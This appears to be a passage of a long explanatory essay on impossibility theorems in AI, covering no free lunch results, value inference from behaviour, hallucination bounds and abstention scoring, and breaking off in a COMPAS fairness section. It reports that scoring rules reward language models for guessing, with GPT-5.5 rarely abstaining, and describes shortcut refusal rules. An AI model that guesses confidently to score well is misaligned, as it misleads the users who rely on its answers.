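| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each learner gets 12 of the 24 guesses right. Any other learner would too, because whatever it guesses for an unseen input, four of the eight completions agree with the guess and four disagree. The same reasoning works for any five inputs with any labels, so the average accuracy on unseen inputs over all 256 functions is also one half.

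Data scientists often choose between methods by cross-validation. They hold back some of the examples, train each method on the rest, and keep the method that does best on the held-back examples. By Wolpert's average, keeping the method that does worst works equally well.

Another kind of no free lunch theorem does not average over tasks. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues describe a version from a 2014 textbook, in which every learner has some task that it will probably do badly but that another learner does perfectly. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), lists the no free lunch theorems among the limits on AI, but also lists "free lunch" results for some settings, including continuous spaces.

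### Does the theorem rule out general intelligence?

The argument against general intelligence is that a general intelligence would do well on problems of all kinds, but no learner beats guessing on average over all problems, so general intelligence is impossible.

This argument fails the overreach test because the theorem also applies to human learners. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) treats scientists as learning methods that turn experimental data into theories. If one scientist predicts new experiments better than another in some possible universes, the other does better in the rest. Scientists still make good predictions in this universe, and an AI doesn't need to work in the others either.

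The faulty step is the uniform average. Wolpert uses it only as a mathematical tool and does not claim that real problems are uniformly distributed. He derives the theorem from a more general formula, which holds for any distribution of problems. In that formula, performance depends on how well a learner matches the problems it meets. In the three-bit example, the formula amounts to multiplying the learner's accuracy on each target function by that function's probability and adding the results. If "same as the first bit" has a probability of 90% and the other seven completions share the remaining 10% equally, the natural guess is right about 94% of the time on unseen inputs, and the perverse one about 6%.

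Wolpert warns that observing that real problems are not uniformly distributed isn't enough. If the 90% belonged to "opposite on all the unseen inputs", the perverse learner would do better. A successful learner needs an inductive bias, which is a preference for some rules over others, that suits the data.

#### Is a preference for simple rules enough?

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) argues that a bias towards simple rules allows a single algorithm to succeed in all interesting domains. Wolpert replies that this merely assumes that simple target functions are more probable, which is consistent with his theorem. He is right that it is an assumption, but it is a much weaker one than expert knowledge of each problem.

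Wolpert also states his result without mentioning probabilities. He says that, after adjusting for the size of each win, cross-validation loses to its opposite on "as many" functions as it wins on. Schurz, in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, objects that such unweighted counts and averages reintroduce the uniform assumption. This seems correct, because counting functions doesn't show how often anyone will encounter them unless they are equally likely.

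Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) make a different objection in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. In the theorems, a learning method works from data alone, but many standard methods also need a model that the user supplies for each application, such as the assumption that two quantities are related by a straight line. One can justify such a method relative to the model without claiming that it works for every problem.

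### Measuring the simplicity of data and networks

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real data are simple and whether neural networks prefer simple rules. Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Hardly any strings are simple in this sense, since at most one in 1,024 has a program 11 or more bits shorter than the string.

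To test the data, they used trained networks to compress the labels. If a network predicts the labels well, one can store the network and corrections for its mistakes instead of the labels. This saved a lot of space for most of the tabular datasets they tried and for two well-known collections of small photographs. Labels drawn uniformly at random, as in Wolpert's average, could almost never be compressed this much.

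They also found a preference for simplicity in several types of network:

- They generated sequences of numbers from arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability that GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer. The larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly.
- GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, so they also tested copies of GPT-2 with random weights and no training. These were exponentially more likely to produce simple, repetitive sequences than complex ones. Training strengthened the preference.
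- They turned tables about airline delays and clicks on advertisements into images, with one pixel for each column. Networks designed for photographs learned these well, though the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing.

In 2025 Chris Mingard and colleagues tested the connection more directly, with networks that learn yes-or-no functions of a few bits. They weakened the networks' preference for simple functions by changing the spread of the starting weights. The altered networks could still fit the training examples, but they did worse on new inputs when the target function was simple. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed this preference themselves.

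People also cite the theorems to argue that experts must choose a learner by hand for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues answer by calculating what happens if somebody tests 100 million methods on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best. With a probability above 99%, the chosen method's error on new examples of the same kind will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back ones. This doesn't contradict Wolpert. If the labels were random, all the methods would score close to 50% on the held-back examples and the chosen one would score about 50% on new ones, which is consistent with the calculation.

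### Learning to be safe from examples

A similar argument claims that no system can learn to be safe in general. No learner can be sure of behaving safely on unseen inputs for every possible meaning of "safe", but developers need a learner for roughly one meaning, which people can describe and illustrate. The theorem doesn't rule out such a learner.

Part of the claim is still true. Training examples alone never determine what a network will do on other inputs, which also depends on its inductive bias. Suppose a chatbot's training examples show it refusing requests to build a bomb and answering harmless questions. "Refuse to help with violence" fits these examples, and so does "refuse if the word 'bomb' appears". The rule about the word is simpler, but a chatbot that followed it would refuse to explain bath bombs and might help with poisons. Goldblum and colleagues cite work in which transformers,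 the type of network behind most language models, learned shortcuts that failed on new cases.

The simplicity bias explains why networks can learn at all, but it doesn't ensure that they learn the rule their developers had in mind. More varied examples help because they exclude more of the wrong rules. Developers have to run tests to find out how many wrong rules remain, since this doesn't follow from the no free lunch theorems.

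### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a theorem about computing time that doesn't average over all functions. In its setup, an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can sample perfect data on what people do in various situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program below a certain size that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. If 5 of 100 possible actions would be human-like in some situation, the program has to choose one of those 5 slightly more than 5% of the time. The margin over chance may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d, where n is the number of bits that describe a situation and d is a constant. She doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

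The proof relies on the task of telling labels that a short program predicts perfectly from labels that no short program predicts much better than chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. Van Rooij and colleagues reason as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has an efficient method. Give it data from Hirahara's task, with the inputs as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
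2. Run the method several times, test each resulting program on fresh data, and keep the best one.
3. If this program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
4. These answers are very likely to be right, so the method has solved an intractable task efficiently. No such method can therefore exist.

Guerzhoy's objection applies to step 1, because Hirahara's data need not resemble data about people. Guerzhoy compares the inference to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because its general type is intractable, even though some puzzles of that type have a special structure that makes them easy. The same proof would rule out learning to tell light images from dark ones, which only requires averaging the pixels.

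Van Rooij and colleagues believe their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have worse data and need better results. Guerzhoy replies that they made the task easier in those respects but may have made it harder by requiring the method to handle arbitrary data. To establish a lower bound, they would need to prove that this change makes no difference.

#### Possible repairs

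One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms, including ones whose output looks random, so data on human behaviour might contain patterns that nobody can learn. Guerzhoy notes that people usually need pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include what they write down, the steps may be learnable even when the final answers alone would not be. If the data leave the steps out, the task may be impossible for a trivial reason. For example, neither a learning algorithm nor another person can predict messages that somebody has encrypted with a secret random key.

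A repaired proof would also have to define "human-like" precisely and account for inductive biases, because a network with a suitable bias could learn quickly even where a blind search through programs would be hopeless.

Researchers have known of a similar gap between proofs and practice for decades. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just three units can fit a given set of examples. Yet developers routinely train networks with billions of weights. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) explains that the proof is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that every training problem is hard. It does mean that the existence of good weights isn't, in general, a reason to expect training to find them.

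### What the performance of AI systems can refute

Van Rooij and colleagues also make claims about actual systems, which evidence can directly support or undermine. They argue that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", that its performance cannot scale up, and that existing systems fail even the low standard in their theorem.

Language models clearly meet the low standard for text written by people, because they predict the next word correctly far more often than a random choice from the vocabulary would. By late 2026, AI systems were also completing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades. These results refute the claim that learning from data cannot produce such abilities.

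These successes don't refute the theorem. It is about all efficiently generated data as situations become more and more complex, so no finite list of successes can contradict it. The successes also don't show that AI systems think as people do. A machine that quickly solves a problem that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades is behaving unlike a person. The 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI researchers mistake artefacts for theories of cognition, and benchmark scores don't address that criticism.

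The meaning test helps here because "human-like" and "capable" are different properties. Van Rooij and colleagues may be right that careful tests will keep finding differences between machines and people. But they go too far when they write that anyone who considers an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough", since this dismisses contrary evidence in advance. For safety, capability usually matters more than resemblance to humans. A system that could break into a bank's computers would be dangerous even if it made mistakes that no human hacker would make.

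### Why behaviour doesn't reveal values

Some researchers hope that an AI could learn what people value by watching what they do, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. But people don't always do what is best by their own standards. They forget, procrastinate and give in to temptation, so the AI has to infer both a person's values and the errors the person makes in acting on them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an AI cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

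Suppose that Sam accepts a cigarette whenever somebody offers one, and buys nicotine patches whenever he visits a pharmacy. Here are two explanations:

- Sam values smoking and also values owning patches. He always chooses the action he values more.
- Sam values not smoking, and he values patches because they might help him quit. He chooses the action he values more, except that when somebody offers him a cigarette, he chooses the one he values less.

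Both explanations predict the same action in each situation, so watching Sam for longer in these situations won't show which is right. But an assistant that accepted the first would buy him cigarettes, and one that accepted the second would keep them away from him.

In the paper, a person's values are a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner p turns values into behaviour and includes all the person's errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) equals that behaviour. For any behaviour and any R, there is a p that makes the pair compatible with that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because p can ignore its input and always produce the observed behaviour.

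An AI that considered all values equally possible could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about such an agent. Whatever the agent does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best it could have done by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

#### Why simplicity doesn't help

So far this resembles Wolpert's theorem, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to solve the problem again. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not:

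1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour. Every compatible pair therefore contains a full description of the behaviour and can't be much simpler than it.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of three absurd pairs. In one, the person values nothing and acts from fixed habit. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment and never makes a mistake. In the last, the person wants the opposite of everything they do and always fails.
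3. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
4. A realistic pair needs more information, because it has to specify each bias and its strength. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last step a conjecture. They support it with evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that individuals change their minds about what is rational. If such judgements depend on who makes them, behaviour alone can't determine which pair is realistic.

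Another part of the result doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any pair (p, R), if −p is the planner that reverses the sign of all rewards before applying p, then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. The reversed pair (−p, −R) takes only slightly more code to describe. So even if the realistic pair were the simplest of all, a preference for simplicity would barely favour it over a pair with the opposite values.

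These results hold for any programming language in which the basic operations are short. Someone could design a language that gives the right pair a very short name, but they would first need to know which pair is right.

#### Why this theorem transfers better

Wolpert's theorem is not a practical limit when the data have a pattern and the learner has a suitable bias. Armstrong and Mindermann allow for both by assuming that the AI knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data would add nothing, and by letting it prefer simple explanations. Their theorem therefore applies to any system, however capable, that tries to infer values from behaviour and makes no other assumptions about how people make decisions.

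The no free lunch result about learning human values doesn't cover a system that only imitates people, because such a system can copy behaviour without separating values from errors, though it copies the errors too. The problem of separating them arises when people want an AI to do better than they do, or to act for them in situations they have never faced.

Asking Sam what he wants would not by itself settle what he values. He would probably say that he wants to quit, but speaking is also behaviour, and a planner can account for it like any other behaviour. His answer is evidence of his values only if we assume that people usually know what they want and report it honestly. That assumption is reasonable, but no amount of behaviour can prove it.

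The theorem does not imply that nobody can know what anyone else wants. If it did, it would fail the overreach test, since people judge one another's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation, and call these normative assumptions. They think a few such assumptions might be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data.

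#### Assumptions that could fill the gap

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people are noisily rational. They choose better options more often, with probabilities proportional to e^v, where v is an option's value to them. If smoking is worth 1 to Sam and refusing is worth 0, he accepts a cigarette with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73% of the time. The assumption rules out the absurd pairs, but it treats every error as random. If Sam wants to quit but gives in to cravings 73% of the time, the method infers that he prefers smoking, and more data will only strengthen that inference.

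Developers who train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers usually make much the same assumption. Random mistakes in those choices tend to cancel out. But if people consistently prefer confident answers because they can't spot the errors, the method counts confidence as something they value.

Researchers can do better by modelling the particular errors people make. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred preferences together with biases such as giving too much weight to the near future. This works when the list of possible errors is roughly right. Another approach starts by assuming that people are noisily rational, then adjusts the model of how a person plans to fit that person's systematic mistakes.

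Language models have further evidence, because their training text is full of people's judgements about one another. Novels, advice columns and court records describe regret, weakness of will and honest mistakes. A model trained on them can probably predict that most readers would say Sam wants to quit. Treating that prediction as the truth about Sam is still a normative assumption, and developers have to decide whose judgements to use when cultures disagree. These assumptions and choices are needed even to learn one person's values, before anyone tries to combine the values of many people.

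## Theorems on hallucination and the claim that language models will always make things up

Limited training data leave a language model uncertain about facts as well as values, and models often make up what they lack. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

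People connected with this paper describe its implications differently. OpenAI's public summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, calls it a misconception that hallucination is inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. But Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, says in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (2026) that hallucinations are inevitable because models "are calibrated to a limited dataset". Both can be right, because a model will sometimes guess wrong if it always answers, but it can avoid guessing by abstaining. People also use the phrase "hallucination is inevitable" for a very different theorem, which would hold even with unlimited training data.

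### A truth that contradicts the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a diagonal argument. They number every model in some class, at every stage of training, and every possible question. They then define a "ground truth" that contradicts each model on the question with the same number, so every model is wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the true answer to question n differs from the answers of the first n models, so the nth model is wrong about every question from question n onward. The class can consist of one model, so for any computable model there is a ground truth about which it is wrong infinitely often.

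The order of the quantifiers matters because the truth is chosen after the model. If a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the constructed truth may be "Lyon". The theorem does not show that any model is wrong about anything in the actual world. It also applies to a program that adds whole numbers correctly. If the constructed truth is that every sum is one larger, that program "hallucinates" by the paper's definition. The inference to real models therefore fails both the meaning test and the overreach test.

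The theorem is more informative when the questions are hard to compute. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of length n that can be made from the letters a and b. There are 2^n such strings, so for n = 100 no computer could print them all. A model can reply that the list is too long, which is true and helpful. This reply is a hallucination under the paper's definition, which allows only one correct output for each input.

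Xu and colleagues concede that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem doesn't cover models with other sources of information, such as a database or a search engine. They still conclude that nobody can use language models automatically for any safety-critical decision without guardrails, human control or other external aids. This may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. A safety-critical job has a particular set of questions and right answers, and the proof gives no reason to expect a model to get those questions wrong.

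### Infinitely many errors can be very rare

A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in use. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from number 21 onwards gives a wrong answer only about one time in a million.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, overlook this possibility. They repeat the diagonal argument and conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional" because each model fails on infinitely many inputs. They add that undecidable questions, such as whether a program will halt, force every model into infinitely many errors. Their proof of this assumes that the model always answers yes or no.

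Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn the point about rarity into a theorem. They describe a training method that can push the probability of a wrong answer as low as anyone likes, whatever the truth is and however often people ask each question. This is consistent with the diagonal argument, because the remaining errors can still be infinite in number. The result relies on several assumptions:

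- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- The training questions come from the same distribution as the questions that people will ask later.
- There is enough training data. To know in advance how much is enough, one also has to know how quickly long questions become rare.

The method in the proof is rote memorisation. It stores the training answers and returns a blank for any question not in the training data. The data it needs grow exponentially with question length. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 characters, and in the worst case the method needs nearly all of them as training examples. That is more than 10^16 times the number of tokens in GPT-3's training data. Suzuki and colleagues also prove, with a no free lunch theorem, that other methods need exponentially many examples unless they assume something about the structure of language.

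So their theorem fails the size test as a prediction about real models, though they don't offer it as one. They conclude only that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the training method, not the diagonal argument. This seems correct. To predict how often models will err, we need a theorem about data.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove a theorem about hallucinations involving arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is the claim that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. If the claim isn't in the training data, a model can't determine whether it is true.

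The theorem also requires the model to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain, and similarly for other percentages. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to whole pieces of information that a language model produces. The pieces that a calibrated model produces with a given probability occur, on average, with that same probability in text from the same source as the training data.

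Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, pushes models towards calibration because it rewards them for predicting text. If a model gave too little probability to a large group of statements, it could improve its predictions by raising the probability of all of them. But a model can predict text well and still produce false statements. A phone keyboard predicts well when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a chatbot that completes the whole sentence about somebody's lunch is probably making it up.

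How much a language model makes up depends on the missing mass, which is the probability that the next fact from the source was not in the training data. Nobody can observe this directly, but Alan Turing found a simple estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. A fact removed at random from the data will be missing from the rest only if it appeared exactly once, so the share of the data made up of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how often the next fact will be new.

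Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false ones) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact. The training data contain no errors, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true as far as the model can tell.

For example, suppose a million training documents describe lunches, 400,000 of them report a lunch that appears nowhere else, and there are 100,000 possible false reports for every true one. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is 0.4 − 0 − 0.003 − 0.007, or 39%. The model has to devote about 40% of its output to lunches it hasn't seen, because new ones occur that often in the source. It can't distinguish the real ones from the false ones, and nearly all the possibilities are false.

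The bound is much lower for other kinds of fact. Titles of published articles usually appear many times, in bibliographies, indexes and their authors' CVs, so few are seen only once. The rules of arithmetic let a model work out sums it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent articles or get sums wrong, although it may do so for other reasons, such as limited capacity. They also warn against taking the theorem to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

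### Generating statements and judging them

Kalai and colleagues generalise this result by comparing two tasks. One is to generate a valid statement, and the other is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the second task after a fashion, by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. The paper proves that a calibrated model's error rate in generation is at least about twice its error rate in judging. The proof goes roughly as follows:

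1. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. If there are E possible errors, accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E.
2. Suppose that this procedure wrongly accepts a tenth of all the errors. Each of them has a probability above 1/E, so the model produces them more than a tenth of the time.
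3. Suppose that the procedure also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training text. A calibrated model then spends about a tenth of its output on rejected statements. Each of these has a low probability, and far more of them are false than valid, so nearly all of this output is false.
4. The errors in steps 2 and 3 are different, so the model errs at least about a fifth of the time when it generates text. In the test, each kind of mistake affects only half the items, so the error rate there is a tenth.

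The exact bound on the error rate in generation is twice the error rate in judging, minus the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, minus the model's miscalibration. This bound can be close to the actual error rate. For example, if a model knows nothing about someone's birthday, it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the procedure rejects every date, including the right one, and its error rate on the test is one half. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and a random guess is also wrong 99.7% of the time.

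For birthdays in general, the paper extends the earlier estimate, based on facts seen once, to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model straight from pretraining should get at least about 20% wrong. The full formula also has terms for chance variation, which reduce the bound to about 18% with 100 million training examples. The paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is about as low as the bound, so nobody can prove a much higher bound under the same assumptions.

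Other errors come from a poor model rather than from missing facts, and a better model can avoid them. In the 1980s many language models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model can't use "She" or "He" at the start of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", so it is wrong at least half the time if the two openings are equally common. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

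### Can a model avoid errors by giving up calibration?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask what happens if a model isn't calibrated. They define the innovation rate as the share of a model's output made up of statements not in its training data. They keep the assumptions that true statements are rare and that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, but drop calibration and a further condition on how often unseen facts occur.

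Suppose at most K statements are true and U are unseen. For any probability δ above K/U, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate (how often the model says something new) times 1 − K/(δU), with probability at least 1 − δ. If K/U is one in 100,000 and δ is 1%, then at least 99.9% of the model's new output is false, with probability at least 99%. Unlike Kalai and Vempala's bound under the same assumptions, this one does not weaken as the training data grows. More data can still help by reducing the innovation rate.

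The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the model has no information about which unseen statements are true. It looks alarming because people want models to say new things, but the assumption is false for many subjects. A model that has learned to add can correctly answer 14,159 + 26,535 without having seen that sum. The theorem therefore applies to facts such as what someone ate for lunch or when their birthday is, but not to most reasoning.

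Das and Srivastava also ran a small experiment that deliberately departed from their assumptions. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews, and human and AI judges decided whether each new text could be a review. The share the judges rejected closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because these models predicted each word from at most six previous words, and failing to read like a review is not the same as being false. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

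### When it pays to abstain

Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been through pretraining. Their counterexample for other systems is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions that it can look up or calculate and otherwise outputs "I don't know", so it never hallucinates if the database is correct. The program isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense, because its replies don't resemble a sample of ordinary text.

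The word "calibrated" has two meanings here. The theorems require calibration in predicting text, while abstaining at the right times requires calibration in estimating how likely an answer is to be right. A developer can give up the first and keep the second. For example, a chatbot that refuses to invent lunches predicts text about lunches poorly, but it can still estimate its own accuracy well.

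Developers already try to do this in post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into a chatbot. The paper argues that hallucinations persist because of how people score models. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Developers who select models by these scores will favour models that guess.

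The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows what happens to a model that is 80% sure. (The preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

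| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. The heavier penalty that Sultan and colleagues used for questions about halting corresponds to a threshold of about 94%.

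A penalty does not remove all errors. At a threshold of 0.9, a model with 95% confidence in its answer should give it, and it will be wrong one time in twenty. The rule also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model with 95% confidence in a false answer will give that answer at any threshold in the table. The 2025 paper argues on logical grounds that current scoring rewards guessing, but it reports no experiment that trains models under different scoring rules to measure the effect.

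### What is lost when a model answers less

Suppose that a model is certain of the answers to 70 questions out of 100 and has a 40% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always answers, it gets about 82 right and 18 wrong. If it abstains on the 30 uncertain questions, it gets 70 right and none wrong. If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores about 64 and abstaining scores 70. Without that penalty, guessing scores about 82 and abstaining still scores 70.

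Which result is better depends on the user. Someone who wants ideas for a crossword clue may prefer the guesses, since a wrong one is easy to spot and does no harm. Someone who asks which of two medicines is safe to take with alcohol probably wants the abstentions.

A model that doesn't know the full answer can often give part of it instead of refusing to answer or inventing the rest. In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) imagines a question about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model knows that the countries were negotiating and that one wanted a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. If it replies "I don't have information about the outcome", it leaves out what it does know. If it claims that the talks cut tariffs by 15%, it is inventing a result. It could instead report what it knows about the talks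 and say that it doesn't know how they ended.

Karpowicz presents this example as a trade-off because users may find the partial answer unsatisfying. His theorem, however, is about how a model's internal components combine their information. Under certain conditions, the combined answer must be more confident than the components justify. He calls this excess confidence "hallucination" even when the answer is correct, so the theorem doesn't show that a model must state falsehoods. He also says it doesn't prove that every model or every query must fail.

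### Measured rates and press reports

Current models still often guess at hard questions. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. This was the highest score so far, but the website also reports a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten.

These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. The hallucination rate on this test is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. GPT-5.5 failed on 43% of the questions, so it gave wrong answers to a little under 40% of all the questions and abstained or gave a partial answer on only about 5%. The questions are deliberately difficult, so neither figure estimates how often the model is wrong in everyday use. But they do show that GPT-5.5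 rarely abstained when it should have, as one would expect if developers reward accuracy alone.

Press coverage of the 2025 paper focused on its argument about scoring. McKay's headline, *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI*, leaves out the other half of the paper, on how errors arise during pretraining, before anyone gives the model a test. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggested that OpenAI might have answered an elusive question, though it noted that the idea wasn't new.

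*Nature* published a later version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Live in the Future reported that the paper explains why GPT-5.5's results were "structurally inevitable". That description is hard to reconcile with the proposal to change the scoring, which would be pointless if the results were inevitable.

### The open-world argument

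In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu rejects the diagonal argument but defends its conclusion. He objects that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and that a model can say "I don't know". He also accepts that Suzuki and colleagues are right about a closed world, where future questions resemble the training data. But he thinks an intelligent system has to work in an open world, where the future may differ from the past and people keep setting new kinds of task.

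Bowen Xu distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In the first, a model contradicts something in its training data, which developers can in principle correct. In the second, it generalises wrongly to a new case. He illustrates the second with Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day, expects this to continue, and is then slaughtered. No amount of past data could have guaranteed that the turkey's prediction would be correct.

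Bowen Xu thinks abstaining does not solve this problem, because a system that abstained on everything new would be only a database. A system told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. Using a second model to check the first one's answers does not solve the problem either, because the checker also has to generalise to new cases.

This is the best argument for the claim that models will always make some things up. A useful model has to go beyond its data, and nothing can guarantee that it will always do so correctly. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't imply any particular error rate. The argument also applies to people, as Bowen Xu accepts, and some people are much more reliable than others. He recommends tolerating hallucination as a normal feature of learning, which seems too general. We can reasonably tolerate a mistaken prediction about an unfamiliar planet,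 but not a made-up birthday when the model could have answered "I don't know".

### When a small error rate is too high

Even a low error rate can do a lot of harm if enough people rely on the answers. A medical chatbot that gives ten million answers a day and is wrong once in a thousand makes 10,000 errors a day. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research with invented court cases, and warn that hallucinations in healthcare could be life-threatening. Xu and colleagues argue that errors in decisions about human life are very likely to be unacceptable.

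These are good reasons to care about a rate that an engineer might call negligible, but they don't depend on the theorems. The theorems also don't show that the most notorious errors, such as invented court cases, are unavoidable. Published court decisions, like journal articles, usually appear in many places, so the estimate from facts seen once gives little reason to expect a model to invent them. A lawyer or a program can also look up each case in a database before filing.

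A patient's allergies are a harder case, because they are arbitrary facts that may appear in one medical record and nowhere in the training data. A model should read the record and abstain if it can't find the answer there. Access to records or a search engine doesn't ensure that it will abstain, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails. If a wrong answer about an allergy is 99 times as bad as a right one is good, the model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

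## Fairness theorems and the claim that no algorithm can be fair

An algorithm can have a low average error rate and still make far more errors about one group of people than another. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported such a difference in COMPAS, software that many American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit further crimes. Researchers who studied the difference proved two theorems, which people often summarise as "no algorithm can be fair". The theorems apply to neural networks with hardly any further assumptions. But they are about particular statistical measures, and drawing conclusions about fairness from those measures requires another argument.

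### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire that covers matters such as past arrests, work and housing, but not race. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and compared them with later criminal records. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

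| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 5 or more, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Score of 5 or more, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Score of 4 or less, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Score of 4 or less, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

The dispute was about four measures that anyone can calculate from this table. Here a tool "flags" a person if it predicts that they will reoffend.

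- The base rate is the share of a group who reoffend. It was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.
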